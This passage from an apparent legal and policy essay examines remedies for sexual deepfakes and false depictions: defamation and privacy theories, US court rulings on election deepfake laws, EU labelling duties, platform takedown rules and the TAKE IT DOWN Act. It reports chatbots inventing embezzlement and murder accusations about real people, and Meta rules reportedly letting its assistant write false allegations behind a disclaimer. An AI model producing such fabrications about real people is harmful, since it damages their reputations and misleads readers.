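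The fourth step has some experimental support, since viewers of fake confessions thought worse of the person shown even when they knew the confession was fake. George's own example, a woman who lost her job after her employer saw a sexual deepfake of her, is less helpful because it doesn't establish that the employer knew the video was fake. The legal difficulty is in the third step. Defamation requires both damage to a reputation and a statement that the audience would take as fact. If a viewer thinks less of a woman because of a picture he knows is invented, her reputation is damaged, but not by a false belief about what she did. A court could accept everything George says about the harm and still decide that defamation doesn't cover it.

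Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, prefers privacy and relies mainly on English law, which has a tort called misuse of private information. The Court of Appeal held in McKennitt v Ash (2006) that the question is whether the information is private, not whether it is true. Keren-Paz compares private information to a gene. If a gene is private, so is every variant of it, and if a woman's naked body is private, so is every picture of it, accurate or not.

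There are also practical reasons for this view. If true disclosures belong under privacy and false ones under defamation, claimants have to argue in court about what they want to keep private. Keren-Paz gives the example of a gay teenager from a conservative religious community whom someone threatens to out. Under the divided system, he would have to tell the court, and perhaps his parents, whether he is gay. A defamation claim would also require the court to hold that calling someone gay lowers them in the eyes of right-thinking people, which would officially endorse a prejudice. English claimants also have longer to sue in privacy than in defamation and can more easily get an early injunction.

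Critics reply that an intimate fake discloses nothing private. Emily Laidlaw, whom Keren-Paz quotes, points out that the source photograph may be public, and that the video exposes only the performer whose body the maker used. The gene comparison answers this fairly well when viewers believe the picture or wonder whether it is accurate, because they are speculating about the depicted woman's body. It is less convincing for a labelled fake, because viewers learn nothing about her from it.

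Keren-Paz argues more cautiously for liability over what he calls "known fakes", and he bases his argument on their effects. In 2015 a leaflet for a rock concert showed the Israeli politician Ayelet Shaked half-undressed, wearing an armband that resembled a swastika. Keren-Paz regards the armband as fair comment on her politics, however vile. He argues that the nudity is different because it humiliated her as a woman and such attacks drive women out of public life. He also cites a study in which people judged someone more harshly after reading satire about them than after reading direct criticism, and an older experiment in which the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as saying that she did.

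These findings support George's claim that reputations can suffer without anyone being deceived. But if satire does more damage than plain criticism, a tort that compensated for all such damage would make satire the riskier of the two to publish.

If a man makes a fake picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself, Keren-Paz would not hold him liable, but sees a good case for liability if she finds out. He could then be sued for making the picture because of an event he may not control. Kirkpatrick, by contrast, holds that the picture wronged her from the start.

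Lawyers, like scholars, have disagreed about which legal claims fit sexual deepfakes. When a 14-year-old in New Jersey sued a classmate over a fake intimate image in 2024, the common-law claims were for disclosure of private facts and intrusion, not defamation or false light. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, sought €100,000 in a criminal defamation case over a sexual deepfake of her.

### What the First Amendment adds

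In the United States, the First Amendment limits all these claims. When a law restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The Supreme Court has set different limits for offensive speech and false speech, and neither set fits intimate fakes exactly.

In 1983 Hustler magazine printed a mock advertisement in which the evangelist Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. It carried a small-print notice at the bottom not to take it seriously. The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because no reasonable reader would have understood the advertisement as fact, but it awarded him $200,000 for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award in Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988).

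The Court reasoned that political cartoonists often mean to wound, and that "outrageous" is too subjective a standard because it lets jurors punish speakers whose views they dislike. A public figure who sues over this kind of publication therefore has to prove that it contains a false statement of fact made with actual malice, and Falwell's excellent evidence of its effect was not enough.

A politician who sues over a labelled sexual deepfake will have to address this decision. George would reply that photorealism leaves no room for parody, but that seems too strong, since the Brandalism videos were both realistic and plainly satirical. A private woman has a stronger case, because the Court was protecting debate about public figures, and a nude picture of an office worker contributes nothing to that debate.

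Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, said at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the armed forces. The lie injured nobody in particular, but a federal law made it a crime. The Supreme Court struck that law down in United States v. Alvarez (2012). Four justices refused to treat false speech as a general category without protection. They pointed out that defamation and fraud laws punish falsehoods that also cause a recognised harm. Two more justices agreed with the result but applied a less demanding test. A statute that banned fabricated pictures of people simply because they were fabricated would therefore be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge.

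State courts have upheld laws against sharing intimate pictures, even though the pictures are real. In State v. VanBuren (2019), a woman had sent nude photographs to a man over Facebook, and another woman used his account to post them publicly. Vermont's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law, because the state had a compelling interest in protecting people's privacy and such pictures had almost no bearing on public affairs. The prosecution still failed, because the woman who sent the photographs had not been in a relationship with the man and the court found no evidence that she could reasonably have expected him to keep them private.

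In State v. Casillas (2020), a man used his former girlfriend's passwords to obtain a video of her having sex with someone else, and the video went to 44 people. Minnesota's Supreme Court upheld the state's law too, although the law's basic offence doesn't require intent to harm.

Both courts relied on a person's interest in controlling who sees her body. Kugler and Pace think the same reasoning should support a ban on labelled fakes, but that is less certain. A defendant can argue that VanBuren and Casillas concerned the exposure of real private information, and that a fake exposes none. The outcome may depend on whether judges accept something like Keren-Paz's gene.

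**A real person in an altered picture.** The Supreme Court came closest to this problem in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002), when it struck down a federal ban on sexual images that only appeared to show minors. Earlier decisions had allowed bans on child sexual abuse material because making it injured real children, and the Court held that this reason did not extend to images made without real children. It did not rule on a separate, unchallenged provision about altered pictures of identifiable children, but it remarked that those pictures affect the interests of real children.

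Federal appeals courts have since built on that remark. The Second Circuit in United States v. Hotaling (2011), the Sixth in Doe v. Boland (2012) and the Fifth in United States v. Mecham (2020) all held that the First Amendment does not protect altered pictures of this kind. The Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in United States v. Anderson (2014) and reached a similar result. The courts relied on the harm to an identifiable child's reputation and wellbeing. An image without a real child in it can be just as fabricated, so fabrication can't explain why the law treats the two differently. These rulings rest partly on the special protection of children, so courts can't simply apply them to adults, but they show that judges accept that a fabricated picture can injure the real person in it.

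### Election deepfakes and the compulsory label

Laws on election deepfakes are more clearly based on truth. By September 2025, 28 US states had laws on deepfakes in political communications, and most of them exempted material with a disclosure, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Several federal courts have considered compulsory labels more than a minor burden on speakers.

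The leading case began with a video that Christopher Kohls posted in July 2024. It imitated Kamala Harris's voice and had her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk then shared it on X without saying it was parody, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, denounced it. In September Newsom signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes, as his lawyers recount in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

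One of the bills, AB 2839, restricted digitally made or altered content that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and was "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The bill allowed satire only with a disclaimer in a prescribed format. Anyone who received the content could sue, even if it had not harmed them.

Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck the law down in August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, and mentioned the fake calls in Joe Biden's voice that told New Hampshire voters not to vote. But he found that the law went well beyond defamation and fraud, because it required only a likelihood of harm and let almost anyone sue. He also found that it discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate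 but not fakes that helped one.

The law failed in court despite its disclaimer provision. In many videos the disclaimer would have filled the whole screen, and Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer for satire "would kill the joke". A disclaimer can spoil satire, though this depends on the format. Kohls had labeled his own video, and it still drew millions of views.

Mendez also suggested how California could write a narrower law. The law could cover false speech that actually interferes with voting or intimidates voters, cover false statements about when and where to vote, or allow only candidates harmed by the falsehood to sue. Most of these suggestions would require an effect as well as a falsehood, as defamation law already does.

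The other bill, AB 2655, would have made large platforms remove or label such content. Mendez struck it down as well, but on the ground that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025. In March 2026, the challengers asked the appeals court to uphold the result on First Amendment grounds too, in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

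Hawaii's law failed in court in January 2026. It covered only political advertisements, but defined them broadly enough to include a satirical post about a candidate. The label had to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as the largest text, and anyone who altered an existing picture had to cite the original. Dawn O'Brien, one of the challengers, wanted to post AI images of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". In *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii agreed with Mendez that the compulsory wording would change the speaker's message. It also objected that the law punished people for creating a risk of harm, whereas defamation and fraud typically require actual harm.

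Montana's law, which came next, requires disclosures on deepfake campaign material, as Ambarian (2026) reported in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*. A political committee had sent out flyers with photographs of candidates, altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three of the candidates complained to the state. On 16 September 2026 a federal judge ordered the state not to enforce the law against the committee and its treasurer, though it stays in force for everyone else, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The order is preliminary, so the court could still uphold the law at the end of the case.

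### One video with and without its label

The litigation over Minnesota's law, which is still in force, shows how much can depend on a label. The law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake close to an election without the depicted person's consent and with the aim of injuring a candidate or influencing the result. It has no written exception for disclaimers, but it defines a deepfake as something so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it.

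Kohls challenged this law too, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabelled copy of the Harris video. The Eighth Circuit ruled on their request for an injunction on 9 February 2026, in a decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The court held that Kohls could not sue, because a video labelled as parody isn't a deepfake under the statute. It held that Franson could, because a reasonable person might believe the same video without the label, which made her repost arguably criminal.

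This decision supports the view that a test of belief contains a disclaimer defence even if the legislature didn't write one. California and South Dakota use similar wording for intimate fakes, so a defendant there could cite it. The decision is less useful under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, where the test is whether a picture is indistinguishable from an authentic one.

The court refused Franson an injunction because she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for. It didn't decide the constitutional question, and it later refused to rehear the case. The trial court has been holding the suit for possible coordination with a similar one by X Corp., according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a page the lawyers have kept updated. In December 2025, a judge found that X hadn't shown the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

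Courts have struck down several laws against deceptive election fakes while upholding laws against sharing genuine intimate photographs. These rulings make more sense as decisions about injury than as decisions about falsehood. Sharing an intimate photograph of a former partner injures one identifiable woman and gives the public no information it needs. The election laws covered speech about candidates, which the Constitution protects most strongly, and most of them let the state act before anyone had suffered a definite injury.

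### The European duty to label

The European Union requires labels and does not treat them as suspect compelled speech. Article 50 of the AI Act has required "deployers" to disclose deepfakes since 2 August 2026. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, unless the use is personal and non-professional. An advertising agency that generates a fake celebrity endorsement must label it. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a neighbour as a hobby probably has no duty under this article, though criminal law may apply to him.

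The Act relaxes the duty for art and satire. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, its makers need only disclose that the work contains such content, in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment. A film could do this in its credits. This partly answers Mendez's objection, since nobody has to cover the picture with a notice. But people who watch only a short clip may miss the credits, and "evidently" will be hard to apply to satire whose humour depends on viewers briefly wondering whether it is real.

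A separate rule covers text. Deployers must disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A false article about a councillor may therefore need no AI label if an editor approved it.

Providers, the companies that supply AI systems, must also mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect. This duty has applied to new systems since August 2026, and a later amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Breaches of the labelling rules can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

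Unlike Louisiana's disclaimer defence, a European label doesn't make content lawful. The Act's preamble says that meeting the transparency duty does not show that a use of AI, or its output, is legal. An agency that labelled a fake nude of an actress would satisfy Article 50 and could still lose a privacy claim. There is evidence that labels only partly change what viewers believe, which is a good reason to keep the labelling duty separate from duties such as privacy.

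### False statements by chatbots

Chatbots are an unusual case because their false statements about people are mostly mistakes. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary falsely described the suit as accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon established that the accusation was invented and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

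In Walters v. OpenAI (2025), a Georgia trial court ruled for the company on several independent grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and the program had reported that it could not open the document. It found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, let alone that it had acted with actual malice, which Walters needed to show as a public figure. Walters had also conceded he suffered no harm.

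The warnings worked rather like a "fake" label, but they covered everything the program produced and did not identify which statements were wrong. The court relied heavily on what this particular reader knew, so the judgment does not establish that a general warning is always enough. If it did, no chatbot with such a warning could defame anyone. As a trial court decision, the judgment also binds no other court. A claimant whose employer had believed a chatbot would have a stronger case.

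Later disputes have done little to clarify the law. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely connected him with the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled that August and made him an adviser on political bias. In October he sued Google over other false accusations, including one of sexual assault. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has sued Google over an AI-generated search summary that wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result, which is the kind of evidence Walters lacked.

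European data protection law also offers a remedy, which does not depend on reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. The person concerned does not need to prove carelessness or harm, or that anybody believed the error.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI said that it could block certain information about him but could not correct the date. A defamation claim over a wrong birthday would be hopeless, because the error damages nobody's reputation. The second complaint, in March 2025, was about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. ChatGPT had said that he murdered two of his sons,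 and had mixed in correct details about his home town and the number of his children.

noyb argues that a small notice about possible mistakes cannot excuse such an answer. A task force of European data protection authorities had taken a similar position in May 2024, when it said that warnings help users to interpret ChatGPT's output but are not enough to satisfy the accuracy principle. On this approach the disclaimer that helped OpenAI in Georgia would not be a defence in Europe.

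The accuracy principle is harder to apply when a user asks for fiction. If a chatbot writes an openly invented story about a real councillor, every detail may be false without anyone having made an error, and it isn't clear what a correction would look like. The principle also doesn't help someone whose secret a chatbot has repeated correctly. That person would have to rely on other parts of the GDPR, such as the requirement of a lawful basis for using personal data or the right to have it erased.

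## What do social media platforms ask before removing a picture?

A lawsuit can take years, and a woman who finds a nude picture of herself online usually wants it gone that day. Her quickest remedy is a complaint to the platform. The people or software handling complaints have far less evidence than a court, so a lot depends on what the platform requires her to show.

| Kind of rule | What she has to show | Former partner's genuine photograph | AI nude marked "fake" |
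|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-based | Someone fabricated the picture, or the poster presents it as real when it isn't | Complaint fails | Succeeds only if the rule covers honest fakes |
| Effect-based | The picture hurt her, or is of a type that the platform presumes to be harmful | Succeeds, perhaps after she supplies evidence | Same |
| Consent-based | She is the person shown and did not agree | Succeeds | Succeeds |

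A woman can find it hard to prove that a picture of her is fake. With luck, she may find the photo it was made from. Otherwise she might have to show that the body in the picture lacks her scar or tattoo, which means describing her own body to a stranger at the company. Detection software can only estimate the probability that a picture is fake. A rule limited to fakes also forces her to say which pictures are real. James Strahler's former girlfriend, who received both real and fake ones, would have had to sort them.

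Lack of consent is also a negative claim, but she can speak to it directly. If she did agree, the poster may have a message or signed release that shows it. A platform can therefore act on her word and let the poster respond with evidence. But the platform may not know whether the complainant is the woman in the picture.

### Two decisions about Meta

Meta's rules once depended heavily on how someone had made a video. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, criticised this in *Altered Video of President Biden* (February 2024). The original footage showed Biden placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest and kissing her cheek. Someone looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, and a Facebook user posted the clip with a caption calling him a paedophile.

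Meta left up an edited video of Biden, and its Oversight Board agreed that Meta's policy required this. The policy covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they had not said, while this clip used ordinary editing to show Biden doing something he had not done. The Board called the policy "incoherent" and told Meta to specify the harms it wanted to prevent, such as interference with elections. It also wanted the policy to cover audio, and it preferred labels to removal where a post broke no other rule.

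This moved Meta towards judging content by its effect, but mainly its effect on voters. Biden's own complaint, that millions of people might think he had groped his granddaughter, had little influence.

Meta announced in April 2024 that it would label much more AI content and, from July, stop removing videos solely because they had been manipulated. It reserved a more prominent label for content especially likely to deceive the public about something important. The ordinary label, at first "Made with AI", soon appeared on real photographs that had only been retouched, and Meta renamed it "AI info".

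The Board treated sexual pictures differently in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (July 2024), which covered two pictures. The first was an AI nude resembling an Indian public figure, posted on Instagram. A user reported it, but Meta automatically closed the report because nobody had reviewed it within 48 hours, then automatically closed the appeal too. Meta took the picture down only after the Board became involved. The second showed an American public figure, nude and being groped. Meta had already added it to a bank of known images, so its software removed new copies automatically.

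Meta said it relied on news coverage when it added the American woman's picture to the bank. This worried the Board because most victims never appear in the news. If a labelled fake of an office worker had appeared on Instagram, she would at best have been treated like the Indian woman.

The Board held that both pictures broke a rule against "derogatory sexualized photoshop" in Meta's bullying policy. It recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and moving the rule to the policy on sexual exploitation. It also rejected labels as a remedy, because the harm comes from people sharing and looking at such pictures, not only from viewers being misled.

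Meta's existing rule on intimate images fit fakes poorly. It covered pictures that were non-commercial or came from a private setting, and an AI nude is not taken in any setting. (Congress had the same difficulty when it first drafted the TAKE IT DOWN Act.) The Board proposed that Meta instead treat signs of AI generation as evidence that the person shown had not consented. Fabrication would then matter only as evidence about consent, and it is good but imperfect evidence because some adult performers make AI pictures of themselves.

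In later cases the Board continued to match the remedy to the harm. In June 2025 it told Meta to remove a video in which a fake voice made the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário appear to promote an online game. The Board treated this as a scam, and a small label would have done little to protect people about to lose money. That month it also considered an audio clip, probably fabricated, of two Kurdish political figures in Iraq discussing how to rig an election. The Board wanted this clip labelled and criticised Meta for labelling some copies of manipulated content and not others.

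### What the written rules said by late 2025

Meta, YouTube, TikTok and X all had separate rules for intimate pictures and for other realistic fakes.

| Platform | Does a label help a non-sexual fake stay up? | Does a label help an intimate fake stay up? | Are genuine intimate pictures covered too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes, unless the post breaks another rule | No | Yes |
| YouTube | It is one factor | No | Yes |
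| TikTok | Yes for some content, but not for a private adult's likeness used without permission | No | Yes |
| X | Probably, because the rule is aimed at deception | No | Yes |

All four companies' written rules gave the woman in the labelled fake and the woman in the former partner's photograph much the same protection. One reason is that Meta, YouTube and TikTok ban most adult nudity, so their moderators can remove a nude picture without deciding whether it is real or whether the woman agreed to it. The reason for removal still matters for penalties and for blocking copies.

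X allows pornography if the people in it consented, so its moderators have to consider whether they did. Its policy on non-consensual nudity covers hidden-camera footage, private pictures posted without permission and faces placed on other people's nude bodies. Anyone can report some of this material, but for other pictures X says it may need to hear from the person shown or her representative.

TikTok's rule on private adults is the closest of the four to a consent-based rule for content that isn't sexual. Suppose someone posts a realistic AI video of a neighbour singing badly and labels it correctly. The neighbour can have it removed under TikTok's rules because she didn't give permission, even though the video deceives nobody and probably does her little damage. Meta would normally leave it up. Public figures have less control on TikTok, which restricts misleading fakes of them in particular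 situations, such as when the fake shows them endorsing a product or a candidate.

YouTube weighs several considerations together. Since June 2024 people have been able to ask it to remove AI-made or altered content that looks or sounds like them. The request normally has to come from the person concerned, and the uploader gets 48 hours to act before YouTube reviews the complaint. YouTube's privacy guidelines list these factors:

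- whether the content is altered or synthetic, and whether the uploader has told viewers so
- whether the person is uniquely identifiable
- whether the content is realistic
- whether it is parody or satire, or has other value to the public
- whether it shows a public figure doing something sensitive, such as committing a crime or endorsing a product or candidate

YouTube doesn't publish the weight of each factor, so it is hard to predict whether it would remove a labelled video in which a schoolteacher seems to shout racist abuse at a pupil. The label is a reason to keep the video up, but its realism and the teacher's identifiability are reasons to remove it. The evidence on fake confessions suggests viewers would think worse of the teacher even if they believed the label. YouTube doesn't list how badly the video has hurt her as a separate factor, although reviewers could perhaps consider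 it under the others.

YouTube would handle a real video of the teacher through its ordinary privacy process, where public interest matters more. That seems right, because a real recording of a teacher abusing a pupil is evidence parents may need to see. Outside sexual content, YouTube has good reason to care whether a video is real.

### What happened when researchers reported pictures on X

Written rules help only if someone enforces them. Qiwei and colleagues, in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), tested enforcement on X by posting 50 AI-generated nude pictures and reporting 25 as copyright infringements and 25 as non-consensual nudity. The pictures showed women who don't exist, so the experiment exposed nobody.

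Within 25 hours, X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright infringement. But in the three weeks the researchers watched, it removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity.

The pictures were of the same kind, so the difference probably came from the reporting route. Copyright complaints in the United States come under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which can make a platform liable if it ignores a valid notice. In 2024 no comparable federal law covered reports of non-consensual nudity. X also seems to have checked very little before acting on the copyright claims, since US law doesn't protect pictures made entirely by AI and it is doubtful that anyone owned a copyright in these.

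The study covered only one platform, 50 pictures and newly made accounts. X's moderators may also have had trouble treating invented women as victims, and a real woman with a matching profile photo might have had more success. But zero removals out of 25 is a very poor result for a policy that plainly covered the pictures.

Copyright is also an odd tool for this purpose, because who owns it has little to do with why someone wants a picture removed. It usually belongs to whoever took the photograph. A woman who took a nude selfie can use the DMCA when a former partner posts it, but if he took the picture, the copyright is probably his. If someone makes a fake from her holiday photo, her rights may depend on who took that photo.

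### The 48-hour removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives her a removal right that doesn't depend on copyright. Besides its criminal offences, the Act has required platforms since 19 May 2026 to act on complaints about intimate pictures. *Public Law 119–12* (2025), the text that the U.S. Congress enacted, sets out the procedure in section 3:

1. The person shown, or someone she has authorised, notifies the platform in writing. A bystander who merely spots the picture can't use this procedure.
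2. She signs the notice, on paper or electronically, and gives enough information for the platform to find the picture and contact her.
3. She states briefly that she believes in good faith that the picture is not consensual, and includes any relevant information that would help the platform determine this.
4. Once it has a valid request, the platform must remove the picture as soon as possible and within 48 hours at most. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

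The duty applies to public websites and apps that mainly host users' material, and to sites that regularly publish non-consensual intimate pictures. It doesn't apply to email, internet access providers or most sites that choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comments page.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. A platform that fails to comply reasonably can face a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). In its guide for businesses, the FTC says the duty also protects people without an account on the platform, and that platforms should give every request a tracking number. It also suggests hashing, which turns a picture into a short code so software can recognise the same picture if someone uploads it again.

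The duty to find copies covers only identical ones, so if someone crops the picture or adds a caption, the woman may have to send another notice. Some forms of hashing can recognise slightly altered pictures, but the Act doesn't clearly require platforms to use them.

### Why she needn't say whether the picture is real

The person sending the required notice doesn't have to state whether the picture is genuine. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) told platforms that the procedure covers intimate images whether "real or fake". A woman can therefore complain about a picture without proving that the body isn't hers or admitting that it is. She can also complain if she can't tell, for example because she was drunk or asleep when the picture was supposedly taken.

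This removes the burden Stella described to Flynn and colleagues, and it avoids the problem Keren-Paz identifies of having to reveal a private fact to protect it.

The notice doesn't have to mention harm either. The platform only has to consider whether the picture is intimate, whether it shows the complainant and whether someone published it without her consent. The removal duty therefore depends on consent, while the Act's criminal offences also depend on harm and, for fakes, on realism.

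The Act is less clear about a picture stamped "AI-generated", which may fall outside its definition of a digital forgery. Section 3 never uses the term "digital forgery" and refers throughout to an "intimate visual depiction", so a woman can argue that platforms must remove an intimate fake even if the stamp would defeat a prosecution.

A platform could reply that a fake doesn't depict her body, and that the Act covers fakes only through its definition of a forgery. The FTC's guide also uses the word "forgeries" and doesn't discuss labels. Her reading seems more practical, since a platform would otherwise have to examine watermarks within the 48-hour deadline.

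### Notices that nobody has verified

A rule that is easy for victims to use is also easy to misuse. The Act requires only a signature and contact details as proof of a complainant's identity, so a man who wants to damage a pornographic performer's income could pose as her and report films she made and posted willingly.

The platform's incentives make this worse. A platform that wrongly keeps a picture up risks a penalty. If it removes a lawful picture, the Act protects it from liability as long as it acted in good faith and the circumstances made it apparent that the picture was published unlawfully. It must also do any checking within two days. ZwillGen, another law firm, considers what triggers the duty to remove a picture perhaps the most significant unanswered question about the Act, because it is unclear how much review a platform may carry out before that duty applies.

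The DMCA has safeguards that Section 3 lacks. The sender of a copyright notice must state under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the owner. The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice to have it restored, and can sue over a knowingly false claim. People abuse the DMCA anyway. In *Forget smear campaigns. Politicians now use copyright law to scrub the truth*, Butler (2026) accuses politicians of using copyright notices to get critical news out of search results. If that happens despite the DMCA's penalties for lying, there is some reason to suspect that Section 3, which has no such penalties, will be abused too.

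President Trump gave critics an easy example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, an American group that campaigns for victims of intimate image abuse, welcomed the new criminal offences but warned that the removal provision was open to misuse and might fail victims.

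The danger is smaller than it would be under a law covering all false or hurtful content. A notice is valid only for an intimate picture, so a politician can't properly use one against an article about his expenses, and a moderator can quickly see that the article contains no nudity. The hard cases involve nudity that matters to the public, such as the photographs American guards took of naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The Act's criminal offences exclude matters of public concern, but section 3 doesn't repeat that exclusion, so a platform would need another reason to keep such photographs up.

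Congress could reduce the risk without asking victims to prove that pictures are fake, by penalising knowingly false notices and letting posters contest a removal after the picture has come down. Appeals would need some care, because a former partner could use one to prolong his contact with the woman. But the picture would stay down during the appeal, and an honest poster such as the performer would have a way to get her work back.

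### Enforcement so far

The FTC began by sending reminder letters in May 2026 to large platforms including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), an account by a campaign group that had briefed the agency, reports that dating companies such as Bumble and Match Group also received them.

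The FTC also warned 12 companies that offer undressing, or "nudify", tools. It alleged that they had broken the Act by having no process for victims to request removal, not by generating the pictures. A nudify company could in principle answer the warning by adding a complaints form. Section 3 deals with pictures that someone has already published, and many of the women whose photographs go through these tools will never learn that there is anything to report.

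If a platform ignores a victim's report, she can complain to the FTC. *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), an FTC alert from September, explains the process. The agency can investigate and seek penalties, but only the platform can take the picture down. Repeating Qiwei's experiment now would be very useful because it would show whether a legal deadline has made reports of non-consensual nudity work as well as copyright claims did.

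### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

Removing pictures from one platform may also only move them to another. MrDeepFakes, the largest site for sexual deepfakes, announced around 5 May 2025 that it was closing, a week after the House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The closure notice cited a service provider's permanent withdrawal, and no connection with the Act has been confirmed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) studied what happened next on three other sites. They named only 4chan, an anonymous message board, and withheld the other two names to avoid sending those sites visitors.

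The researchers counted posts each week from November 2024 to September 2025. For each forum that hosted sexual deepfakes, they forecast the number of posts using a weighted mix of other pornographic forums on the same site. They chose the mix to closely match the deepfake forum's post counts before the House vote. They then estimated the vote's effect as the gap between the forecast and the actual count afterward. To see how unusual each gap was, they repeated the analysis treating each of the other forums as the affected one, and ranked the results.

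| Forum | Average weekly posts above or below forecast | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Website A's deepfake forum also gained about 111 more newly active contributors a week than forecast. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 4chan threads and found requests for sexual fakes in 86 per cent of them. Users often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates, and most targets seemed to be private individuals.

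The results are good evidence that sexual deepfakes did not decline on these sites, but weaker evidence that the Act or the closure caused the increases. Posting on Website A began to diverge from the forecast in mid-March, before either event and around the time platforms faced a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan had been offline for much of late April. AI image tools were also improving throughout the period, which would have increased posts in AI forums with little effect on the ordinary pornography forums used to make the forecast.

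The study also can't show whether the removal duty works, because its data end almost eight months before the duty began. It measured the response to a new criminal law and the loss of one large site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that any of the three sites were taking pictures down during that time.

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that when Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, many of the forum's more than 90,000 subscribers moved to the newly opened MrDeepFakes. They argue for paying more attention to the businesses that such sites rely on, including search engines, payment processors and hosting services. MrDeepFakes survived years of bad publicity and closed when a supplier stopped serving it.

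Removal can still help an individual woman a great deal, because her employer and her family are much more likely to see a picture on Instagram than on Website A. But she has to know the picture exists before she can send a notice, and the site has to respond to it.

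## What do AI companies tell their models about real people?

A woman can send a removal notice only after someone has made a picture of her and posted it. An AI company can act earlier, by having its model refuse to make the picture. AI companies set out their rules on this in model specifications and in usage policies, which govern what customers may do with the model. They enforce usage policies largely by restricting or closing accounts.

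Two requests, one for false content and one for true content, help compare these documents. In the first, a user wants a written confession in which a named neighbour admits stealing from a school's charity fund. The neighbour isn't a public figure and stole nothing, and the user wants the words "This is invented" at the top. In the second, a user uploads genuine medical records stolen from a clinic and asks for a summary of one named patient's treatment.

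A rule against deception would allow both the confession and the summary, since the confession is labeled and the records are real, while a rule requiring consent would forbid both. Under a rule about effect, the summary's likely harm would count heavily against it, but whether the confession is allowed would depend on who will read it and what they will do next.

### Meta's disclaimer rule

Meta had an unusually pure truth-based rule. It was in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. Reuters reported on the document in August 2025. According to *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the Reuters story as carried by Global News, the assistant could write an article alleging that a living British royal had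 chlamydia, as long as it added a disclaimer that the allegation was untrue. The document described the allegation as "verifiably false".

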